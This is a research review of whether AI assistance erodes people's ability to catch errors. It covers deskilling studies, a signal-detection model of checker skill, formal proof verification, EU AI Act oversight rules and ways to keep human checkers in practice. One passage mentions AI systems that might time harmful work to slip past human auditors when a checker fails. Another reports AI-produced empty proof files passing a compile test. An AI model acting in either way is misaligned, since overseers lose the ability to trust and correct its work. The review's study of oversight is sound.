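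*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied people playing the board games Connect Four and Othello with an AI assistant. Those who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to play better without it afterwards, and those who asked it what to do tended to play worse. The pattern is similar to the one in Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment. Here too, participants chose how to use the AI, so this is only a correlation.

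### Why minutes of use cannot show a lasting loss

The adults in Liu and colleagues' online study had learned fractions years earlier, and 13 minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that knowledge. A simpler explanation for the results is that the people without AI were better warmed up for the final problems. They had just practised on 12 problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake, while many people with AI had only copied answers.

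Liu and colleagues suggest two other causes. People who have just received instant answers may find ordinary work slow and unpleasant by comparison. They may also have had no chance to discover that they could solve the problems themselves. Either effect might wear off within an hour, or grow if people used AI every day. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which, because they tested people immediately after removing the AI.

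To show a lasting loss, researchers would need to measure the skill first, let people use AI long enough for the skill to fade, and test them again after a delay. They would also need a comparison group of similar people who kept working without AI, since skills can change for other reasons.

Trattner cites one study with a more relevant duration. Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary school students, and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores. Lower exam scores are far more serious than a lost warm-up. But the students were still learning, so the result fits never-skilling better than an expert's loss of skill. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who adopted AI.

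### Whether people can still find errors

Solving fraction problems is only indirectly related to checking someone else's work. Experiments on fact-checking are more relevant because participants have to decide whether a claim is wrong.

Trattner points out that people often mistake a drop in performance when AI is removed for a loss of skill. Suppose an analyst found 60% of planted errors before he ever used AI, and now finds 90% with it and 60% without it. His own skill hasn't changed, and the 30-point difference shows how much the AI helps him. Only a comparison with his earlier performance, or with similar people who kept practising without AI, could show a loss.

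Trattner describes an experiment in which 552 American adults practised judging health claims. Some saw an AI's verdict first, some had to examine evidence and give their own judgement first, and others practised with sources alone. Right after practice, the two AI groups judged 89% and 92% of claims correctly with the AI, but only 69% and 64% without it. They always judged the claims with AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

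About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims without AI. People who had examined the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the verdict first, and may have done slightly worse (p = 0.052). This suggests that extra effort during practice doesn't always preserve skill. But Trattner notes that the study had no group without additional practice, so it can't show whether anyone gained or lost skill overall.

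A study by Rani and colleagues, which Trattner also reviews, followed people who discussed claims with an AI over four weeks. They judged claims better with its help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not improve from week to week, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder claims could have caused this. Another study in the review, by DeVerna and colleagues, found that imperfect AI fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Participants could see the AI's advice during the test, so the study measured the effect of bad advice, not a loss of skill.

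Self-reports are even weaker evidence. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. By the last survey, nearly all respondents used AI daily, and they had become less confident that they could prove the AI's answers to difficult problems were correct. They may just have become more realistic. Each survey had 21 to 36 respondents, not always the same people, and there was no comparison group.

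Most participants in these studies were members of the public or students. The colonoscopy studies remain the closest test of whether professionals who have used AI at work can still spot a problem without it, although the doctors were looking for growths in patients rather than errors in someone's work.

### Telling apart lost skill, lower effort and changed attention

A reviewer who finds fewer errors with the AI switched off may have lost the ability to recognise them, or she may be making less effort or looking in different places. An employer would have to respond differently to each cause, but can't tell them apart from the detection rate alone.

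Budzyń and colleagues proposed that AI might leave doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which sounds more like lower effort than lost skill. AI may also change how doctors direct their attention. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was also being used to detect polyps. In a letter responding to the study by Budzyń and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov interpreted this as doctors looking for the AI's marks instead of for polyps. However, Troya and colleagues measured this change while the AI was on, so their study doesn't show that the habit persists when it is off.

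It may even be sensible for doctors to shift their attention when they use AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in another letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend less time scanning each image and more time making sure the camera reaches every fold of the bowel. She might then find more polyps with the AI, even though she would find fewer without it. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

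An experiment could distinguish the three explanations by changing the conditions of the test:

| Explanation | What the reviewer does | What should restore her performance |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | Stops looking too soon | More time and a reward for each error she finds |
| Changed attention | Looks in the wrong places or waits for a prompt | A reminder to search the whole file, or a few days without AI |
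| Lost skill | Looks at the error and doesn't recognise it | Renewed practice |

Suppose the ministry has 40 experienced analysts. It could choose 20 at random to check forecasts with an AI model for a year while the other 20 continue without one. All 40 would look for planted errors without AI at the start, at the end of the year and a month later. In each test, some would receive a bonus for every error they found, some a reminder of where to look, and some neither. The ministry would compare the two groups under each condition, since a bonus might help everyone.

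If the analysts who used AI did worse in the ordinary test but caught up when they received a bonus, the problem would be effort. If only the reminder helped, the problem would be attention. If they still did worse with both the bonus and the reminder, lost skill would be the most likely explanation, and the ministry could measure how much practice it took to recover. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of errors caught would take about 350 chances to catch an error in each group, or 18 per analyst. Each condition would need about that many, so a reliable answer would take more analysts or more planted errors.

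The Polish and Norwegian results suggest one more comparison, in which some of the analysts who used AI give it up completely for a few weeks before the last test while the rest keep using it on other days. If only those still using it did worse, the effect would be real but short-lived, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect. The ministry could then prepare people for a planned switch to manual work by taking AI away a little earlier. This would help less in an emergency, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators who had to take over without warning.

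Reduced effort can also lead to lost skill. An analyst who makes less effort for a month has probably lost nothing, but after five years of barely looking at the work, he may have lost skill through lack of practice.

### Skills that people no longer need

Some skills are not worth preserving. Few people regret that accountants can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads, and a ministry would waste money trying to preserve this ability. Margondai and colleagues point out that past fears about new tools have often been wrong. They cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

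Margondai and colleagues also suggest that generative AI might be different from calculators and notebooks, which took over arithmetic and storage but left people to put the reasoning together. Generative AI can do that part too. They regard this as a hypothesis with only early support. They also cite less reassuring research on an older technology, satellite navigation. People who habitually used it had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

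Trattner suggests that unaided skill matters most when people use a tool repeatedly, the task involves strategies they can learn, they are likely to face similar situations without the tool, and mistakes have serious consequences. By this standard, the analyst can safely forget how to write most spreadsheet formulas. He should be slower to give up his sense of which pupil totals are plausible, because he needs it whenever he signs off the model's work, even if the model is always available.

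One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said a possible response to the Polish study was "who cares if more cancer is identified", and also raised the opposing worry that an unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. The first argument would be persuasive if doctors using AI found more than they used to find alone, but in the Polish clinics they didn't.

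## Why better AI can leave weaker human reserves

Human checkers can lose their skill even when nobody is careless. Suppose the ministry's AI model finds nearly every error in its forecasts. Analysts could still check some forecasts without it to maintain their skills, but this would take time and find almost no errors the model had missed. A manager who weighed the time against the results would probably end these checks. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), which draws on interviews with hospital staff, records this reasoning. In a discussion of lost skills, an administrator said, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another participant asked what would happen when the AI failed and they had forgotten how to think.

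Gan and Gan's mathematical model of this choice quantifies a problem much like Anthropic's "paradox of supervision". In their main example, an organisation lets its staff's skill fade even though it foresees the loss and bears all the harm from missed errors. It does so because a better checker makes that skill less useful on an ordinary day.

### How the model measures detection

The model uses signal detection theory, a standard way to describe how well someone can tell two kinds of things apart. In the model, each forecast makes a reviewer suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion of sound forecasts varies around an average of 0, and her suspicion of faulty ones varies around a higher average. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is called d′ ("d prime"). If d′ is 0, she can't tell faulty forecasts from sound ones.

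She flags a forecast when her suspicion passes some threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also produces more false alarms, which are sound forecasts that she flags by mistake. Her detection rate is:

detection rate = Φ(d′ − Φ⁻¹(1 − false-alarm rate))

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a point. If she may flag only 5% of sound forecasts, her threshold must be Φ⁻¹(0.95), or 1.645. She finds half the errors with a d′ of 1.645 and 90% with a d′ of 2.93.

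A person and an automated checker each supply some evidence about whether an error is present. If their evidence is independent, the squares of their d′ values add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline is what people notice without any training in the task. Gan and Gan set it at 0.25, which is enough to find about 13% of errors.

### Why a better checker leads to less practice

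In this model, the value of extra skill depends on how much evidence the organisation already has. Staff with a skill of 2.46 find 50% of errors without a checker, and one more unit of skill would raise this to 61%. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, the same unit raises detection from 72% to 79%. With an excellent checker that contributes 16, it raises detection from 99.6% to 99.7%.

Practice costs the same in all three cases, so an organisation that wants to minimise its total costs pays for less of it when the checker is better. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in their checker:

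| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps a little training, because the first units take few resources, but no routine practice. When its checker fails after a long period of working well, its staff miss 78.5% of errors, compared with 87.4% for people with no training in the task. The organisation then starts to rebuild its skill and closes most of the gap within ten periods.

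Judged only by average results, the best checker is still worth using despite the loss of human skill. The simulated checkers are unavailable 20% of the time. Even so, over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest, and its total costs are lower.

The ministry has more reason for regret if errors are more common or do more damage when the checker fails. A software change might disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time. Someone who deliberately plants errors could also wait for the checker to fail. Gan and Gan raise this possibility for AI systems that try to get harmful work past human auditors, although their model doesn't cover an opponent who chooses which errors to make.

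An organisation could instead set a minimum, such as always finding at least half of the errors. This doesn't raise costs with the two weaker checkers, because their users already keep enough skill, but it raises costs by about 15% with the best one. Organisations that don't bear the full harm have less reason to set such a minimum. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm finds 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

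### Flagging more work during a failure

Staff who have lost skill can still catch more errors by lowering their threshold for flagging them. In the organisation with the best checker, these staff have a d′ of about 0.857 without it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their threshold is 1.645 and they detect Φ(0.857 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.788), or 21.5% of errors. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the threshold falls to 0.842 and they detect Φ(0.857 − 0.842) = Φ(0.015), or 50.6%.

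This creates a lot more work. Suppose 10 forecasts in a batch of 1,010 contain errors. At the lower false-alarm rate, staff flag about 52 forecasts, including 2 of the faulty ones. At the higher rate, they flag about 205, including 5 of the faulty ones. Someone then has to work out which flagged forecasts are wrong, which these staff have already struggled to do. The tactic works best when the flagged forecasts can wait until the checker is running again.

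### Why training after a failure comes too late

*AI Debris* (2026) observes that organisations often expect human abilities to return once they remove an AI system. Staff may be able to relearn these abilities, but they still have to check work in the meantime.

Suppose the ministry needs a skill level of 1 to meet its standard without the checker. Staff lose 10% of their skill each period, and any training that starts when the checker fails takes four periods to have an effect. The ministry has to get through the current decision and the next three with the skill it already has. If it starts with exactly 1, it will have 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729. To have 1 left for the last of these decisions, it has to start with:

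1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

Skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1. In general, the starting level has to be *K*/*q*^(*L*−1), where *K* is the skill required, *q* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods training takes to have an effect. A longer delay requires a higher starting level. If training took 12 periods to have an effect instead of four, the ministry would need to start with about 3.2.

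The required starting level would be lower if training were already under way. If trainees due to qualify next period will add 0.2, a starting level of 1.15 is enough. The requirement also falls if staff regain skill by checking manually during the failure, or if the failure ends early.

### What Gan and Gan assume

All of these figures are illustrative, because Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate at which skill fades and the quality of each checker rather than estimating them from a real workplace. The simulation assumes that staff lose 15% of their skill each period, while the training example uses 10%. A period could be a month or a year.

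The result that better checkers reduce practice also depends on how many false alarms an organisation allows. It holds at any false-alarm rate above about 2.3%. Under a stricter limit, reviewers with little evidence catch very few errors, and each extra piece of evidence can be worth more than the last. Improving a weak checker might then make human skill more valuable. This exception disappears once the checker can find at least half the errors without skilled staff. Some tools also need an expert to interpret their output, which would be another reason to keep experts.

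The model covers only failures that the organisation knows about. If new kinds of work gradually make a checker less accurate, the ministry may not notice, so it wouldn't start retraining its staff. The model also leaves out automation bias, so while the checker works, real staff could miss more errors than the table shows.

A better AI checker could leave staff with less practice at finding errors, which would weaken their skill and lead them to miss errors they would once have caught. Researchers have measured parts of this process in pilots and colonoscopy doctors, but no study has yet followed it from start to finish.

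Gan and Gan propose to test this by giving a checking tool to teams in random order and measuring how well each team finds errors without it. If skill stayed the same despite less practice, or a little training preserved it, their concern would matter less for that task. The study would have to be large because the expected loss is small relative to the measurement error. In their example, staff who get no practice or training lose only 0.37 in a period on d′², a measure of how well they tell faulty cases from clean ones, but a test with 100 of each has a standard error of about 0.8.

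### Skill that matters only when AI fails

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. Involving a worker lowers the firm's output while the AI is working. The firm does it only because the worker may need the skill when the AI fails.

They distinguish between a more capable AI, which does better work when it functions, and a more reliable AI, which fails less often. If a firm's workers can't leave, greater reliability leads the firm to invest less in their skills because it expects to need them less often. Greater capability doesn't change this investment, because the AI's output when it functions doesn't depend on how skilled the workers are.

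In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a more accurate AI checker reduces practice even if it fails just as often as before, because people also help find errors while it is working. This seems closer to how office staff use AI. An analyst who reads a forecast alongside the AI's comments adds her own evidence, so her employer has less reason to pay for her skill each time the AI improves.

Reliability also affects how workers learn. In Singh and colleagues' model, skill grows when people handle the cases where AI fails and fades when they leave working AI to do the job. To keep their skill constant, workers have to stay involved in a share of the work equal to:

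γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, φ is how quickly people learn from being involved, and γ is how quickly skill fades. With Singh and colleagues' illustrative values (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), workers need to be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails only 5% of the time. A more reliable AI therefore requires giving up more of its advantage to preserve skill that the firm will need less often.

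This conclusion depends on how much people learn from checking work that turns out to be correct. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which uses a similar model, considers the case where such checks also build skill. If checking correct work teaches as much as handling a failure, the required share in the example falls to 37.5%, however reliable the AI is. If it teaches half as much, the share is about 53% when the AI fails 5% of the time. The paper expresses doubt that people learn well this way, citing the mammography study in which inexperienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. But that study measured how far people deferred to an AI, not what they learned from checking it.

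Workers who can change jobs prefer employers that build their skills, so a firm may involve them more to attract them. Its investment may then shift from the least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to turn into an adequate reserve, to the most skilled, who gain most in future wages. Workers can also take their skill to a competitor. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a firm that trains its workers earns 7.465 per worker, while an otherwise identical firm that doesn't train earns 7.732 because it benefits from the skill the first firm built.

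### Where machines can check without people

If machines check work better than people can, an organisation may have little reason to keep people in practice. In mathematics, for example, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, in November 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A person who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

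The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within about a day. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from the ones before. According to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), several independent programs also accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

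The certification followed four conditions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists them. The code has to state the right theorem, compile in full, and contain no changed definitions or extra assumptions. Independent kernels also have to accept the proof, in case Lean's own kernel has a fault. Lean's developers fixed an earlier kernel fault within four hours of discovering it.

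Keeping a human reserve to check every step of such proofs would waste money. People are slower and less accurate than the kernel, and if one proof-checking program stops working, another can take over. Mathematicians still have to work out what a proof means, but they can know it is correct without doing so.

The same approach could cover more of the work that people now check by hand, including software whose required behaviour someone can state exactly.

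### When someone has to judge the aim

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a valid proof in the proof checker Lean may establish something other than the intended claim, because Lean's kernel checks the proof but not whether the statement expresses that claim. The Riemann proof largely avoided this problem because Lean's library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that many experts had examined, but most work has no such statement.

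Suppose someone had proved that the Department for Education's funding code correctly multiplied the rate by the number of pupils in each council on its list and added up the results. The proof would have been valid, but the total would still have been £370 million too low because the list omitted an area. Requiring the calculation to count every pupil in England exactly once would have exposed the omission. But someone would have had to think of that requirement, which takes much the same knowledge as asking whether the forecast file lists the right councils.

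AI models that translate mathematics into Lean can get the statement wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that all five files its system produced in a first run were empty, yet they passed the test because an empty file compiles without errors. After the developers fixed this and another problem, the system produced a correct definition but left out the theorem.

*AI4SLT* (2026), which formalised part of the theory behind machine learning, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI model's own review. The model couldn't complete the proofs and kept proposing more drastic rewrites. A person eventually found counterexamples to the statements.

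Software has the same problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of formal specifications for verified code, classified 80 problems and found that 21 involved a wrong interpretation of the task. But the audit also gives a reason not to rely on people alone, which is that human evaluation can miss subtle bugs. Claude's attempts to write proofs sometimes exposed faults that an automated comparison of specifications had missed.

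*Beyond Correctness* concludes that human auditing can't be eliminated, because no mechanical test can establish that the code means the same as the original theorem. This is a good argument against relying on a compiler, but it doesn't rule out using an AI model to read both versions and judge whether they match, as a person would. Models may well become better than most people at this too.

Deciding an organisation's goals is harder to hand over to AI. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that expert review won't keep up as AI-generated arguments surpass human ability, so formal proof will become more important. But it also suggests, with real uncertainty, that knowing what people want may be inseparable from being a person.

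An AI model may be able to predict which school funding formula a ministry's officials would choose, but ministers are still responsible for the choice. They need staff who understand the formula well enough to explain how it affects a small rural school. Explaining the formula is a narrower skill than checking every calculation, but it isn't clear whether staff could keep that skill if they never did any of the calculations themselves.

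### When the checker shares the author's mistakes

Lean's kernel works differently from the AI models that write proofs for it. An AI model reviewing another model's report is much less independent, and Gan and Gan acknowledge that their formula for adding evidence is wrong when checkers make the same mistakes.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models as judges of factual claims. Two models from different families, Qwen and Gemma, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors overlapped more than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. This was a single run, so model family may still matter in other cases.

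AI systems may also make the same mistakes because people left something unwritten. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI system that scores work against written criteria. The possible causes it lists include unstated conventions, shared training and disagreement among the human raters. If an unstated convention is the cause, a colleague who knows it may spot an error that every model misses.

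A second model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The best current models would probably find more errors.

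Human skill is worth most for the errors that all the available models miss, because the checker does not help the ministry catch them even while it is running. In Gan and Gan's example, another unit of skill finds 11 more errors in every 100 when the checker contributes nothing, compared with about 1 in every 1,000 when an excellent checker is working. A manager who looked only at the checker's average accuracy would see the smaller figure and cut the practice.

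## Ways to keep human checkers competent

Laws, licences and company rules can protect skills practice that managers would otherwise cut, and some industries have relied on them for decades. The best-known rules on human oversight of AI are in the European Union's AI Act.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the Act deal with the people who use and oversee AI. Providers are the organisations that develop AI systems, and deployers are those that use them.

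| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

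The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later dates when it amended the Act in July 2026, after delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. The December 2027 date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The August 2028 date covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems in use by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

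The amendment also weakened Article 4. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the new wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller companies. Even the stricter version covered only part of what a checker needs, because an analyst can understand how language models go wrong without knowing which councils are about to merge.

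Article 14 is mainly about system design. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires a high-risk system to let overseers interpret and override its output, stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, among other things. Awareness may achieve little, since people trained on automation bias in Skitka and colleagues' aviation study still missed events that the automated aid had not flagged.

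For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duty to choose competent overseers. That duty presumably continues while the overseers do the job, but the article requires no minimum amount of practice and no test. A deployer could appoint an analyst with 20 years' experience in 2028 and have little idea by 2035 whether she could still find an error alone. The Commission has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could fill this gap.

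Most office work will fall outside both articles. If a ministry in an EU country used AI to forecast the cost of school funding, for example, probably only the literacy duty would apply.

### When oversight rules give false reassurance

A rule that requires human oversight can do harm if people can't provide it. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argued this in 2022 after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The policies relied on people to oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggested that people couldn't. In Green's view, such policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate, because an agency can point to its human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm. The reviewer may also take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

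Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. One reason oversight often doesn't work is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* applies similar reasoning to the EU. It describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

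Green's argument is strongest against rules that require only that a person be present. An overseer who misses subtle errors can still stop a system that has obviously gone wrong, or help someone who complains about a decision. The argument is also compatible with rules that require overseers to practise and to prove they can do the job.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

American regulators require reactor operators and airline pilots to keep practising after they qualify. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Before flying, an airline pilot must have made at least three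 take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

The minimum for reactor operators is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. Under the same rule, an analyst would spend four to five hours a week checking forecasts herself.

The pilots' rule counts take-offs and landings, so meeting it doesn't by itself show whether a pilot could diagnose an unfamiliar failure. That skill matters for oversight, and it was one of the thinking skills that had declined in Casner and colleagues' study.

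Regulators have been less strict about manual flying in general. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and training. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used and monitored automation could still fly well by hand. The FAA also could not easily find out how often pilots flew by hand, and without those figures it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

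Some evidence supports requiring recent practice. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted how well they flew a manual approach to landing, and did so better than total experience or time since flight school. The study was observational, so it can't rule out that pilots who flew more had other advantages. Still, the result is a reason not to choose overseers by seniority alone.

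Gan and Gan also cite research that found people lose unused skills faster for mental tasks and tasks that require accuracy than for physical ones. Checking office work might therefore require more frequent practice than flying manually does, but checking forecasts or code has no established equivalent of the 90-day rule.

### Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can write down her own view before she opens the AI's, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. This prevents anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. At the ministry, the analyst would list what looked wrong with a forecast before reading the model's list. The ministry could later compare her first and final answers to see how often the model's list helped her and how often she dropped a correct objection after reading it.

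Making people think before they accept an AI's advice has better experimental support than most measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that did this reduced overreliance, though people tended to dislike them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) adds that such interruptions help only if people engage with them instead of clicking through out of habit.

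Pre-commitment may improve today's decision without preserving skill. It brought no lasting advantage in the fact-checking experiment that Trattner describes.

The main drawback is time. If a full check takes half an hour, checking all 20 forecasts would take ten hours a week. The analyst could fully check four of them in two hours. The ministry should choose those four at random, because she might otherwise pick the easiest.

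### Scheduled work without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. This gives people practice at finding problems that haven't been flagged for them.

Occasional days without AI may not be enough to keep checkers competent, since the Polish colonoscopy study found a decline in performance on such days. Periods of a few weeks without AI might work better, but the Polish result is uncertain, and neither that study nor the Norwegian one compared different schedules.

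Working without AI costs more as AI gets faster. Suppose AI makes a task *k* times as fast and staff do a share *s* of the tasks without it. Their total working time is then

1 + *s*(*k* − 1)

times what it would be if they always used AI. Doing 5% of tasks unaided adds 5% to working time if AI doubles their speed, but 45% if AI makes them ten times as fast. An employer can avoid this by setting the minimum in hours, as the rule for reactor operators does, though staff then practise on a shrinking share of the work.

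Checkers can practice on work that isn't live. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. Analysts could check old forecasts whose errors are already known. They would get immediate feedback, and a mistake would do no harm. However, the ministry would have to keep adding forecasts, because an old set may not cover the range of problems in new ones.

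### Planted errors

People who check a reliable AI rarely find anything wrong. Planted errors give them more to find and show whether they would have noticed real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a checker who misses a planted error could take a break, change tasks or get more training.

Planted errors may also teach people what to look for. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, although the study did not test whether the improvement lasted.

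A handful of planted errors is too few to measure one person's detection rate precisely. A reviewer who finds 14 out of 20 has an observed rate of 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If a manager ranked staff on results like these, the order would mostly be due to luck.

Errors planted in live work might escape, so someone has to list them and remove any that reviewers miss. Planting them in copies of the work is safer, but reviewers may recognise a test and try harder than usual. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the results for surveillance, and that any measure becomes less useful when people start working to improve their score. Reviewers might learn which kinds of error the ministry usually plants and stop looking for others.

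### AI use that colleagues can see

If the analyst uses a shared workspace to ask a model about her pupil total, a colleague may notice that her file lists the wrong councils. In Chow and colleagues' scenarios, people also reported a greater intention to ask colleagues for help when exchanges with the model were visible. The evidence is thin, because that experiment didn't test whether people in a real workspace read each other's exchanges or correct them.

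Reading colleagues' exchanges with a model takes time. In a team of eight where each person asks ten questions a day, everyone would have 70 exchanges to read. At 20 seconds each, that is about 23 minutes a day. If people shared only the exchanges about a joint project, and only with others working on it, there would be less to read, and the readers would be the people most likely to spot a problem.

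Visibility also has a drawback, because colleagues often think less of people who disclose using AI. Atlassian's research suggests that this penalty depends partly on the organisation's culture around AI. If a team punished naive questions, people would probably go back to asking them in private chats.

### Pair work

Some teams have started to schedule time together to replace the contact lost to AI use. In *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, Rogelberg (2026) reports for Fortune on Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Fung said on a podcast that work could become lonely because everyone spent so much time with their agents. The company introduced hackathons and lunches where employees program in pairs and show each other how they use Claude Code. Fung considered both successful and said she learned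 something every time she watched someone work.

This is a team leader's impression, and the article reports no measurements of errors or skill. It also isn't clear that the lunches train people to check code. An Anthropic spokesperson said that programmers used to pair up to work through hard problems but now increasingly do so to see how a colleague uses the tools. Watching a colleague probably helps them get better results from an agent, but they might learn more about its mistakes by looking for a planted defect together.

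A weekly hour of pair work takes 2.5% of each person's 40-hour week. Two people who watch the same screen may also rely on each other or on the same aid, as the crews in Skitka and colleagues' study may have done. Their checks would be more independent if each person looked for problems alone before they compared findings.

### Protected mentoring time

Juniors learn the reasons behind corrections through mentoring. But mentoring is easy to cut because it reduces senior staff's output now, while the benefit comes years later, possibly at another employer. It is harder to drop for a deadline if the organisation sets aside time for it in advance.

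The evidence for this measure is mostly indirect. For example, Emanuel and colleagues studied engineers who sat near their teammates, but they did not examine a mentoring scheme or the effects of AI. Two hours a week would take up 5% of a senior analyst's working time.

How people spend those hours probably matters as much as how many there are. For example, a junior analyst could check a forecast without AI, and a senior analyst could then do the same and explain what she looks at and why. The junior analyst would make and correct her own mistakes, and the senior analyst would get some unaided practice she might otherwise miss.

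### Asking authors to explain their work

AI lets people submit work they don't understand. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, gave this as a reason for their experimental rules for 2027. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

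An author who has to explain a proof has a reason to understand it first, and may find a gap while working through it. In an office, explaining a forecast to a colleague would also restore some of the conversation that people lose when they ask a model instead. The colleague might ask, for example, where its list of councils came from.

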